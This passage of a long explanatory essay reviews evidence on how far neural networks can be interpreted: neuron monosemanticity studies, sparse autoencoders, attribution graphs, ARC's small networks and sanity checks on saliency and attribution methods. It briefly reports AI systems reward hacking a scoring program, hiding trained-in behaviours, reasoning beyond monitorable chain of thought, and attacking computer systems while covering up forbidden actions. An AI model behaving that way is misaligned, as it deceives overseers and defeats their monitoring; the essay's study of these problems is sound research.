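The two figures are not comparable. The 2023 figure counts neurons in one network whose descriptions predicted their activations well, while the 2026 figure counts poles in a newer, larger network that seem to have one main job. A neuron could have a single job and still fail the 2023 test because GPT-4 described that job badly. Mowshowitz makes the same objection in thezvi, writing that nobody showed a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%.

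A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata estimates about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in the network have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is only about four percentage points. The network has not changed since 2023, so the rise must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both, but Cammarata's figure does not show how much each contributed.

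Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. Several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one job or two depends partly on how the job is described. Cammarata replies in effect that the number of things sharing a neuron matters less than why they share it. That is a fair defence of his research programme, but it also means the 90% figure gives the argument little support.

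Other studies have found neurons to be less specific. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept in language models consistently respond to other concepts too. Different concepts tended to produce activations of different strengths, with little overlap. If one concept activates a neuron at around 2 and another at around 6, a researcher who looked only at the strongest activations could correctly report one meaning, while a researcher who looked at all of them could correctly report two.

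*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that explanations of AlexNet based on neurons are less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata already accepts that old architectures can produce messy neurons.

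### Three tests on one model

On 10 November, Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

In the first test, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Someone who wants to explain one prediction can therefore ignore most of the neurons. Those neurons may still matter for other predictions, because the strongest neurons differ from token to token.

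However, loss is an average, so a small rise could hide the failure of a rare but important ability. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058. That could mean every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss on one token in a hundred rose by 5.8 while the rest stayed the same. The test also doesn't measure whether people can understand the 320 remaining neurons.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones it affected, then sorted these patterns into groups they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode or had one that mattered far more than the rest, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for "Tornado". They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They conclude that a neuron's important activations have a small number of describable functions, which is a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's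 essay.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In the second test, another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text, but random text makes the test easy. Suppose a neuron responds to every western American state and its description mentions only Colorado. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would reveal the mistake, but few random passages mention any western state. Leaving the rare "Tornado" mode out of a description would also reduce accuracy very little.

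The third test was more demanding because a model had to predict the strength of each activation from the description. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with the model's predictions for each token. This undid 73% of the damage that perfect predictions would have undone. For example, if switching off a neuron added 10 units of loss and perfect predictions could remove 8, the model's predictions would remove about 5.8.

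This test would miss whatever a neuron does when it fires weakly. It also measures the effect of replacing only one neuron at a time, so it cannot show whether the errors would cancel out or build up if researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulations.

Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions captured nothing that drives the neurons. But this method can't reveal a second cause that a description omits.

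### A neuron that adds "John"

Both the 2023 project and many of Cammarata's examples started from the text that makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, Anthropic, 23 November 2026) instead looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to turn each neuron's output vector into a list of words.

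One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, was active in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron added "John" through its negative pole, that is, by subtracting its vector. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires omits the name, so someone relying on that description would miss this simple function.

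Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This suggests that people can interpret the neurons involved in a fact even when the fact is spread over many of them.

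The words "at once" limit what the 1% shows. The "John" neuron passes, but when it is active, a researcher would still have to look at other neurons to find out whether the text is about computer security or the Bible.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

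These results are encouraging because they didn't require training a dictionary of features first. The weaker detection is unsurprising, because a trained classifier can combine evidence from anywhere in the model, and a broad category such as harmful text may not correspond to any small set of neurons.

### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues' ablation figures came from a single model. On 28 November, a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the smallest share of neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

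The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in Google's smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. The same happened in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts).

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
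| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a person trying to read a model, the number of neurons involved in a prediction matters more than their share of the total. Someone who read one neuron's description a second would need almost four hours for a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and more than 79 hours in the largest. Cammarata expects size to help because larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He compares the work to a crossword in which each answer limits the others. As models grow, the descriptions might become easier to write while each prediction involves more of them.

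inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's choice of what to ablate affected the result. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always active, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, their procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%, which is still sparser than any Gemma 3 model.

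In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. An expert that receives mostly numbers, for instance, will contain neurons that seem to specialise in numbers. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

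inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs and plans a separate study of what they mean. Despite the post's title, the results don't show that neurons lack clear meanings. The post also credits researchers at Transluce, who showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and accurate.

### What readable neurons would settle

The first reactions to Cammarata's essay varied widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day might be among the most important in the history of deep learning, though in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he warned that Cammarata "may well not be right". Interpretability researchers were calmer. One commenter, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, said that they, including Leo Gao, thought the work was "fine". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied with a sceptical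 parable. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky became slightly less pessimistic.

If Cammarata's findings hold up, they remove one reason for thinking that networks will always be opaque, because researchers would not have to untangle arbitrary mixtures before they could start. A network would also come closer to meeting Lipton's standard of decomposability, which requires every part to have an intuitive explanation. Even neurons with unfamiliar functions may be describable. One that Cammarata found tracks a feeling that English has no word for but most readers will recognise, the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.

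Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the information passing between neurons could still be mixed together in superposition. Linda Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token, but not in the neurons. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons but only 4,096 numbers in its residual stream for each token, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

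A description that works on ordinary text may also be wrong in situations unlike the training data. People turned to interpretability partly because they wanted warning of harmful behaviour in those situations, as testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). The same post notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results apply to those laboratories' unpublished models.

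Nanda also doubts that researchers could guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something together that none of them suggests alone. This could happen even if every description were correct. In Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs, and the combination that matters may involve more than two neurons.

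Cammarata partly agrees. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting point but expects the behaviour to be made of smaller parts that researchers will have to find by looking. Each part might have a clear and harmless meaning, so an auditor who read every description one by one could still miss the deception.

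## How much of a large model has been explained?

Researchers have worked out how the parts of a large model work together only in selected cases. Nobody can give a single percentage for how much of a model has been explained, because the field has no agreed unit to count. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field still lacks a clear account of what a circuit is, so two researchers could study the same model and disagree about how many circuits it contains. Existing figures measure narrower things, such as how often a method gives a useful result or how closely a readable copy of the model matches the original.

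### A quarter of the prompts

Attribution graphs, the diagrams that showed the Texas step between Dallas and Austin, are among the most detailed explanations of a commercial model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own impression, with no fixed standard for "satisfying", and it might differ for other prompts. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample, and say that even these explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

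One success was explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The model produces one token at a time, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so it had candidate rhymes before it began the second line rather than finding one only at the last word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit".

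Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have had no features for the planned words. They could not tell which, because any step missing from a graph may be one that the method failed to capture.

Another case shows how an explanation can be correct and still miss most of the cause. The researchers studied a model that had learned, as part of an experiment, to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training. One flaw was that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the scoring program's flaws contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the effect came from other features, including some for herbs, that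 had acquired a direct link to "chocolate". Suppressing the flaw features nevertheless changed the answer to "vegetables".

Suppose "chocolate" scores 10 and "vegetables" scores 9, and the flaw features supply 2 of the 10 points. Removing them lowers "chocolate" to 8 and reverses the result, even though most of its score came from elsewhere. An intervention that changes an answer therefore shows that a feature matters, but not that it is the main cause.

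According to notes on *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. Researchers cannot interpret the corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's.

Those corrections can carry much of the computation. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post, reports scores for graphs of two prompts about capitals. The completeness score was 0.83, so about 83% of the input to the graph's parts came from readable features or the prompt, and the rest came from corrections. The replacement score was 0.53, so only about half of the prompt's influence on the answer passed through readable features at every step. The replacement score is lower because losses compound from step to step. If 83% survives each step, 57% is left after three steps and 47% after four.

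Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can usually see the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, though testing it takes longer. Studying 1,000 prompts at an hour and a half each would take 37 working weeks and, at their success rate, produce about 250 satisfying explanations. Their most consistent finding was that the model's mechanisms are complex even for simple prompts. They think only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe those mechanisms faithfully.

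Some evidence suggests that researchers can ignore much of this complexity for some purposes. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) looked for the part of a model, at a given size, that best approximates the full model's output. In several language models, a small part, mostly early-layer components, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. That may be enough to explain a typical answer, although even a small part can be impossible to interpret. It is not enough for someone worried about rare answers, because a model with a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply in each conversation will give about 1,000 of them in a million conversations.

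### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a model's activations exactly. If the squared size of an activation is 100 and the squared difference from its reconstruction is 15, the features miss 15% of the activation. This share is easy to measure, but it does not show what the missing part contains.

The missing part is likely to include rare features, because the autoencoder is trained to minimise its average error. Suppose one feature would reduce the error by 5 whenever it occurs, but it occurs once in a million tokens. Including it lowers the average error by 0.000005. A trivial feature that reduces the error by 0.1 on one token in a hundred lowers the average by 0.001, which is 200 times as much. If the list has room for only one of them, training will favour the trivial one. A longer list helps, but the autoencoder can learn the rare feature only if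 it occurs often enough in the training text.

Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who led the work on the cat and car neuron, as saying that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Researchers can measure a reconstruction error they cannot interpret, much as astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity without seeing it. Olah's remark comes closer to claiming permanent opacity than most statements by people in the field, but he offers it only as a possibility.

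Counting the features that researchers have named overstates how much people understand, because a feature may be less clear than its name suggests. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

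Researchers can test what the features capture by comparing them with a simpler tool, the linear probe, on a practical task. To build a basic probe for cats, a researcher averages a model's activations on texts about cats. With three neurons, the average might be 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text, she multiplies its activations by these numbers and adds the results. Activations of 1, 0.2 and 0.4 give a score of 0.94, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0 give 0.08, so a cut-off of 0.5 would label only the first text as being about cats. A probe finds only the one thing the researcher already knew to look for and explains nothing else about the model.

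Sparse autoencoders nevertheless generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful work such as detecting lies, according to the Astral Codex Ten post. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, when classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features recognised harmful requests less reliably than a simple probe if the requests differed from the training examples. The features may omit some of what the model represents about harm, though a classifier limited to a few features may also lose information that the full list contains. In a June 2026 note published alongside Ayonrinde and Lindsey's, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

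### The second-largest number

Commercial models are hard to explain partly because they do so many things. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of networks that each do one simple thing, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest they had seriously tried to understand had 432, and they had failed.

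These networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and update their neurons after each. The smallest that ARC describes handles lists of two, where the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten parameters. ARC's hand-built version of it works like this:

A = ReLU(x − A′ + B′)

B = ReLU(−x + A′ − B′)

Here x is the number the network has just read, and A′ and B′ are the neurons' previous values, which start at 0. ReLU replaces negative results with 0. At the end, the network picks the first position if A is larger and the second if B is larger.

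If the list is 3, 5, then A is 3 and B is 0 after the first number. After the second, A is 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and B is 0 because −5 + 3 − 0 is negative. A is larger, so the network correctly picks the first position. This explanation is complete for lists of two, because A always ends up as the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B as the amount by which the first exceeds the second.

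The trained version has slightly unbalanced weights, so it sometimes confuses two numbers that are very close together. To derive how often this happens, ARC divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions, each with its own simple formula. In four of them the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, the formula's weights for the two numbers are equal only to within about one part in 2,048. The resulting error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

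ARC counts this derivation as an explanation because it estimates how well the network performs from the network's structure, without relying on a sample of its answers. A full explanation must also depend on no more coincidences than training could have produced. ARC counts these in bits, with one bit for a yes-or-no check that could equally have gone the other way. The explanation of the two-number network needed 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons within regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total of 40 plausibly matches how much training had to get right. The limit on coincidences excludes explanations that merely list every case. In deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, and a list of them would soon contain more information than the weights.

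The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far:

C = ReLU(C′ + D′)

D = ReLU(x − C′ − D′)

For a list that begins 4, 9, 7, their values are as follows.

| Number read | C | D | C + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

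C holds the maximum before the latest number, and D holds how much the latest number raised it. Three more neurons build on these, and two of the three track the maximum with one recent number left out. This is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. In this list, the maximum drops from 9 to 7 only when the 9 is left out.

ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16. ARC could not match most of those 16 to neurons in its own design. Most of the 11 neurons after the first five have dense connections to the others, and the small approximations in the account of the first five matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore knows a good way to do the task and that the trained network does something like part of it, but cannot derive why the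 trained network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%.

ARC's standard is unusually strict. Many people would accept "it tracks maximums with one number left out" as an explanation of the larger network, even if it does not account for the errors. Size isn't the only obstacle, since Nanda and colleagues explained a 512-neuron network well, though its task, addition, has much neater mathematics. But ARC points out that language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so fully understanding a language model would include understanding how it does them. Kimi K3 has more than six billion times as many parameters as the network that ARC could not fully explain. ARC says it would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as by testing it on samples.

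### Changes of aim

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This goal is less ambitious than understanding everything a model does, but it would still require methods that work on far more than a quarter of prompts.

Google DeepMind's team changed its approach late that year, as its leader, Neel Nanda, explained in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team would now judge its work by measurable tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems. Nanda was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was in a safety test. Researchers can investigate a question like that without first decomposing the whole model.

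Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

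His reasons concern urgency. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. This may become less informative, because newer models can do more without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written working, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

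These reasons would apply even if full understanding were certain to arrive in 20 years, so they don't imply that it is impossible. But the 6-to-18-month horizon suggests that Lindsey does not expect it soon enough to help with the models companies are releasing now. In 2025, he and his colleagues had already warned that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because there was a significant chance that their methods had missed the problem.

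The ambitious aim still has defenders, including ARC and Leo Gao of OpenAI. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director commits the next six months mainly to finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do and using them to detect and correct misalignment (goals or behaviour that developers did not intend). The director calls this an ambitious bet. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Cammarata's findings about neurons do not show that interpretability will soon be solved.

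### When AI systems do the reading

The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. A person who spent one minute on each, day and night, would need 57 years to examine them all. Examining every part of a large model would therefore have to be automated.

Machines already do much of this work. AI agents wrote Goodfire's descriptions of neurons, and the probe-prompting post presents a program that sorts the features in an attribution graph. The program runs prompts that vary one concept at a time, such as the state in a question about capitals, and groups the features that respond in similar ways. According to the post, manual analysis is the main bottleneck in reading the graphs.

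When one AI system interprets another, people may not understand the interpreter either. One response is to use an older, weaker model that they have more reason to trust. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones, based on the hypothesis that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, the weaker model already has most of the concepts it needs. It would have the most trouble with concepts that only the stronger model has, and these may be the ones people most need to know about.

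Someone who learns from an AI system that a model got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas understands that single answer as well as if she had drawn the graph herself. She can also test the claim by replacing Texas with California in the model's intermediate step. She cannot check a whole model this way. She could check a random sample of 500 feature descriptions and find that 95% were right, but if that rate held for all 30 million features, 1.5 million descriptions would be wrong and she would not know which.

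ARC is willing to use explanations that no human reads. It wants an algorithm that works through a network's structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of a rare event. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, see interpretability as ultimately a human project, with methods that are useful only as far as people can understand and trust them.

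If ARC succeeds, people could learn more about a network's risks than they could from any readable summary, even if the network remained opaque to them in Humphreys's sense. But an engineer who learned only that the chance of a dangerous action had risen from one in a million to one in a thousand would know to stop using the model without knowing what to change in it.

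## Do the explanations describe the network or the person explaining it?

Cynthia Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations, especially for problems such as vision. For these problems, she told Bornstein, "Interpretations are completely within the eye of the beholder." Researchers can simplify a network's response by pointing to a face neuron, but they can't be certain that the neuron detects faces. A complex model might have many explanations, and Nautilus quotes her asking whether people just pick the one they "want" to be correct.

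Her objection contains two worries. An explanation may describe something that isn't in the network, or it may describe something real when other explanations fit just as well. Researchers have tested the first worry by applying their explanation methods to networks that have learned nothing, and the second by counting how many explanations of one network pass the same tests.

### A face or static

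The face neuron in Bornstein's essay comes from *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015). Lecture slides from the Swedish university KTH (2017) reproduce the paper's description of a face detector, a group of 13 × 13 neurons that respond to the same feature in different parts of the image. The group responds to human and animal faces despite changes in size, pose, lighting and surroundings. The training photographs included many faces, but "face" was not one of the categories, so the network did not learn the concept from its labels.

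Yosinski's software could also start from random static and adjust it to find the picture that a neuron responds to most, as *Zoom In* later did. For AlexNet, this produced ghostly but clearly recognisable caricatures of the labelled categories.

The search had help, however. A rule called a natural image prior restricted it to pictures with the kind of structure that real photographs have. In simplified form, the search maximises

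score = activation − penalty for looking unnatural

Suppose one pattern of static raises a neuron's activation to 100 and a drawing of a face raises it to 80. If the penalties are 50 and 5, the search picks the face, which scores 75 to the static's 50. Without penalties, it picks the static. When Yosinski removed the rule, the search still found an image that the network labelled with maximum confidence, but it was pure static. He showed that in many cases most of the images that strongly activate AlexNet's neurons look like static to people.

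The caricatures therefore look the way they do partly because of a rule that people chose, which supports Rudin. But the static does not show that the neuron fails to detect faces, because nearly all possible images are static and the network was not trained on them. The restricted search is more useful because it shows what kind of natural-looking picture excites the neuron. Yosinski's webcam demonstration also supports the name "face neuron", because it used live video rather than artificial pictures. The name fairly describes how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs, but it would mislead someone defending the network against an attacker, who can use any image.

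### Heat maps of scrambled networks

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, meaning how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. If a model's output is 3 times one pixel plus 1 times another, the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second.

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and redrawing the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks got more than 95% of their training examples right by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new images.

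Gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM changed when the weights did. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. A crisp outline of a bird seems a convincing explanation of the answer "bird" because a person would look there too.

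Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so their products are also 0, and the map takes the shape of the digit even if the network's weights are random. On photographs, randomising the top layers scrambled which parts of the map counted for and against the answer, but people could still make out a bird.

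*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the test's result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, good and bad maps may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Maps from Guided Backprop then highlighted the object that determined the answer and differed from the maps of a random network.

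Adebayo and colleagues' results prove that Guided Backprop's maps can look right when the network has learned nothing, so looking right is poor evidence that a map reflects what the network learned. The results don't prove that Guided Backprop always ignores the network. The two-object test avoids this problem only because the experimenters know which object matters, but a doctor with a heat map of an X-ray usually doesn't know what the correct map would look like.

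### An attribution with the wrong sign

Feature attribution methods give each input, such as an applicant's income, a number for its contribution to an output. "Feature" here means an input rather than something the network represents internally. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for a baseline, a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the inputs don't interact, each one gets the attribution it would get on its own. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete and linear.

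A model with a single input shows what can go wrong. Completeness then leaves no choice about the attribution:

attribution = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Suppose f(x) = x² − x, the case to be explained is x = 1, and the baseline is the two points x = −0.8 and x = 0.8. The output is 0 at x = 1 and averages 0.64 over the baseline (1.44 and −0.16), so the attribution to x is −0.64. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the output from 0 to 0.11, although many users would take the negative attribution to mean that raising x lowers the output.

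The attribution is misleading because it depends on what the model does far from the case being explained. If another model gave −1.84 instead of 1.44 at x = −0.8 but was otherwise the same, its baseline average would be −1 and its attribution would be +1, even though the two models behave identically near x = 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near a case and any attribution, some model has both. This holds if the models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, and the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. Someone who knows only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of beating random guesses about what a change in the input would do.

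This is a worst-case result, and training might not produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at finding whether an input should go up or down to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. Simpler methods, including gradients, could do better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as bad as guessing.

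The mistake can affect decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. That doesn't follow. If the second model's output at −0.8 is 0.16, the attribution is exactly 0, but the output still changes with x.

Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again, as many times as necessary. In the example, computing f(1.1) answers the question. This meets Rudin's objection for questions about what a model would do, because the answer comes from running the model itself, but it doesn't show how the model produces its output. The attribution of −0.64 was a correct comparison of one case with two others. The error came from using it to answer a different question.

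### Features in untrained networks

Researchers have run similar checks on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. Another language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features would fire.

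The descriptions often scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, and the gap between the two narrowed as the models got larger. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

The control suggests why. A random network has learned nothing, but it still processes the word "cat" the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The description "fires on 'cat'" will then hold for new text too. Testing a description on unseen inputs can therefore show that the researcher didn't imagine the pattern, but the pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

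Heap and colleagues also found that features in later layers were less tied to single words in trained models but stayed simple in random ones, a difference the scores did not reflect. They cite an earlier study of chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Researchers can therefore answer the criticism by using a random baseline to look for features that only a trained network has. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a good candidate, because nothing in random weights would connect photographs of the bridge with its name in several languages.

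### Objects with a known design

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. Bornstein quoted Martha Farah's remark about researchers inventing brain images, but she was describing a worry she may not have fully shared. The title of her review, *Brain images, babies, and bathwater*, suggests she thought critics might discard too much.

Removing part of a neural network, or ablation, can show that the part is necessary without explaining how the network works. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells a joke by the biologist Lazebnik about how a biologist would study a radio. The biologist collects a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each and listens. If the radios buzz, the biologist correctly concludes that the transistor is necessary for normal sound, but still doesn't know how the radio works. An engineer would trace the wiring and draw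 a circuit diagram, from which she could build another radio.

Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the essay comparing object recognition to Go, had earlier proposed a way to test such methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a classic computer chip as if it were an organism and studied it with popular methods for analysing brain data. Many neuroscientists hoped that bigger datasets would reveal how the brain processes information, but Jonas and Kording objected that nobody could tell whether the resulting insights were correct. Engineers already understand a microprocessor at every level, so they can check a method's results against what they know.

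In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features represented by 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%, and 99.9% when every feature was equally common. Autoencoders can therefore find the true features, but an accurate reconstruction does not show that they have found them.

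The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used a random baseline. They trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points, and compared them with normal autoencoders on four standard measures.

| Measure | Normal training | Kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
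| Finding a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

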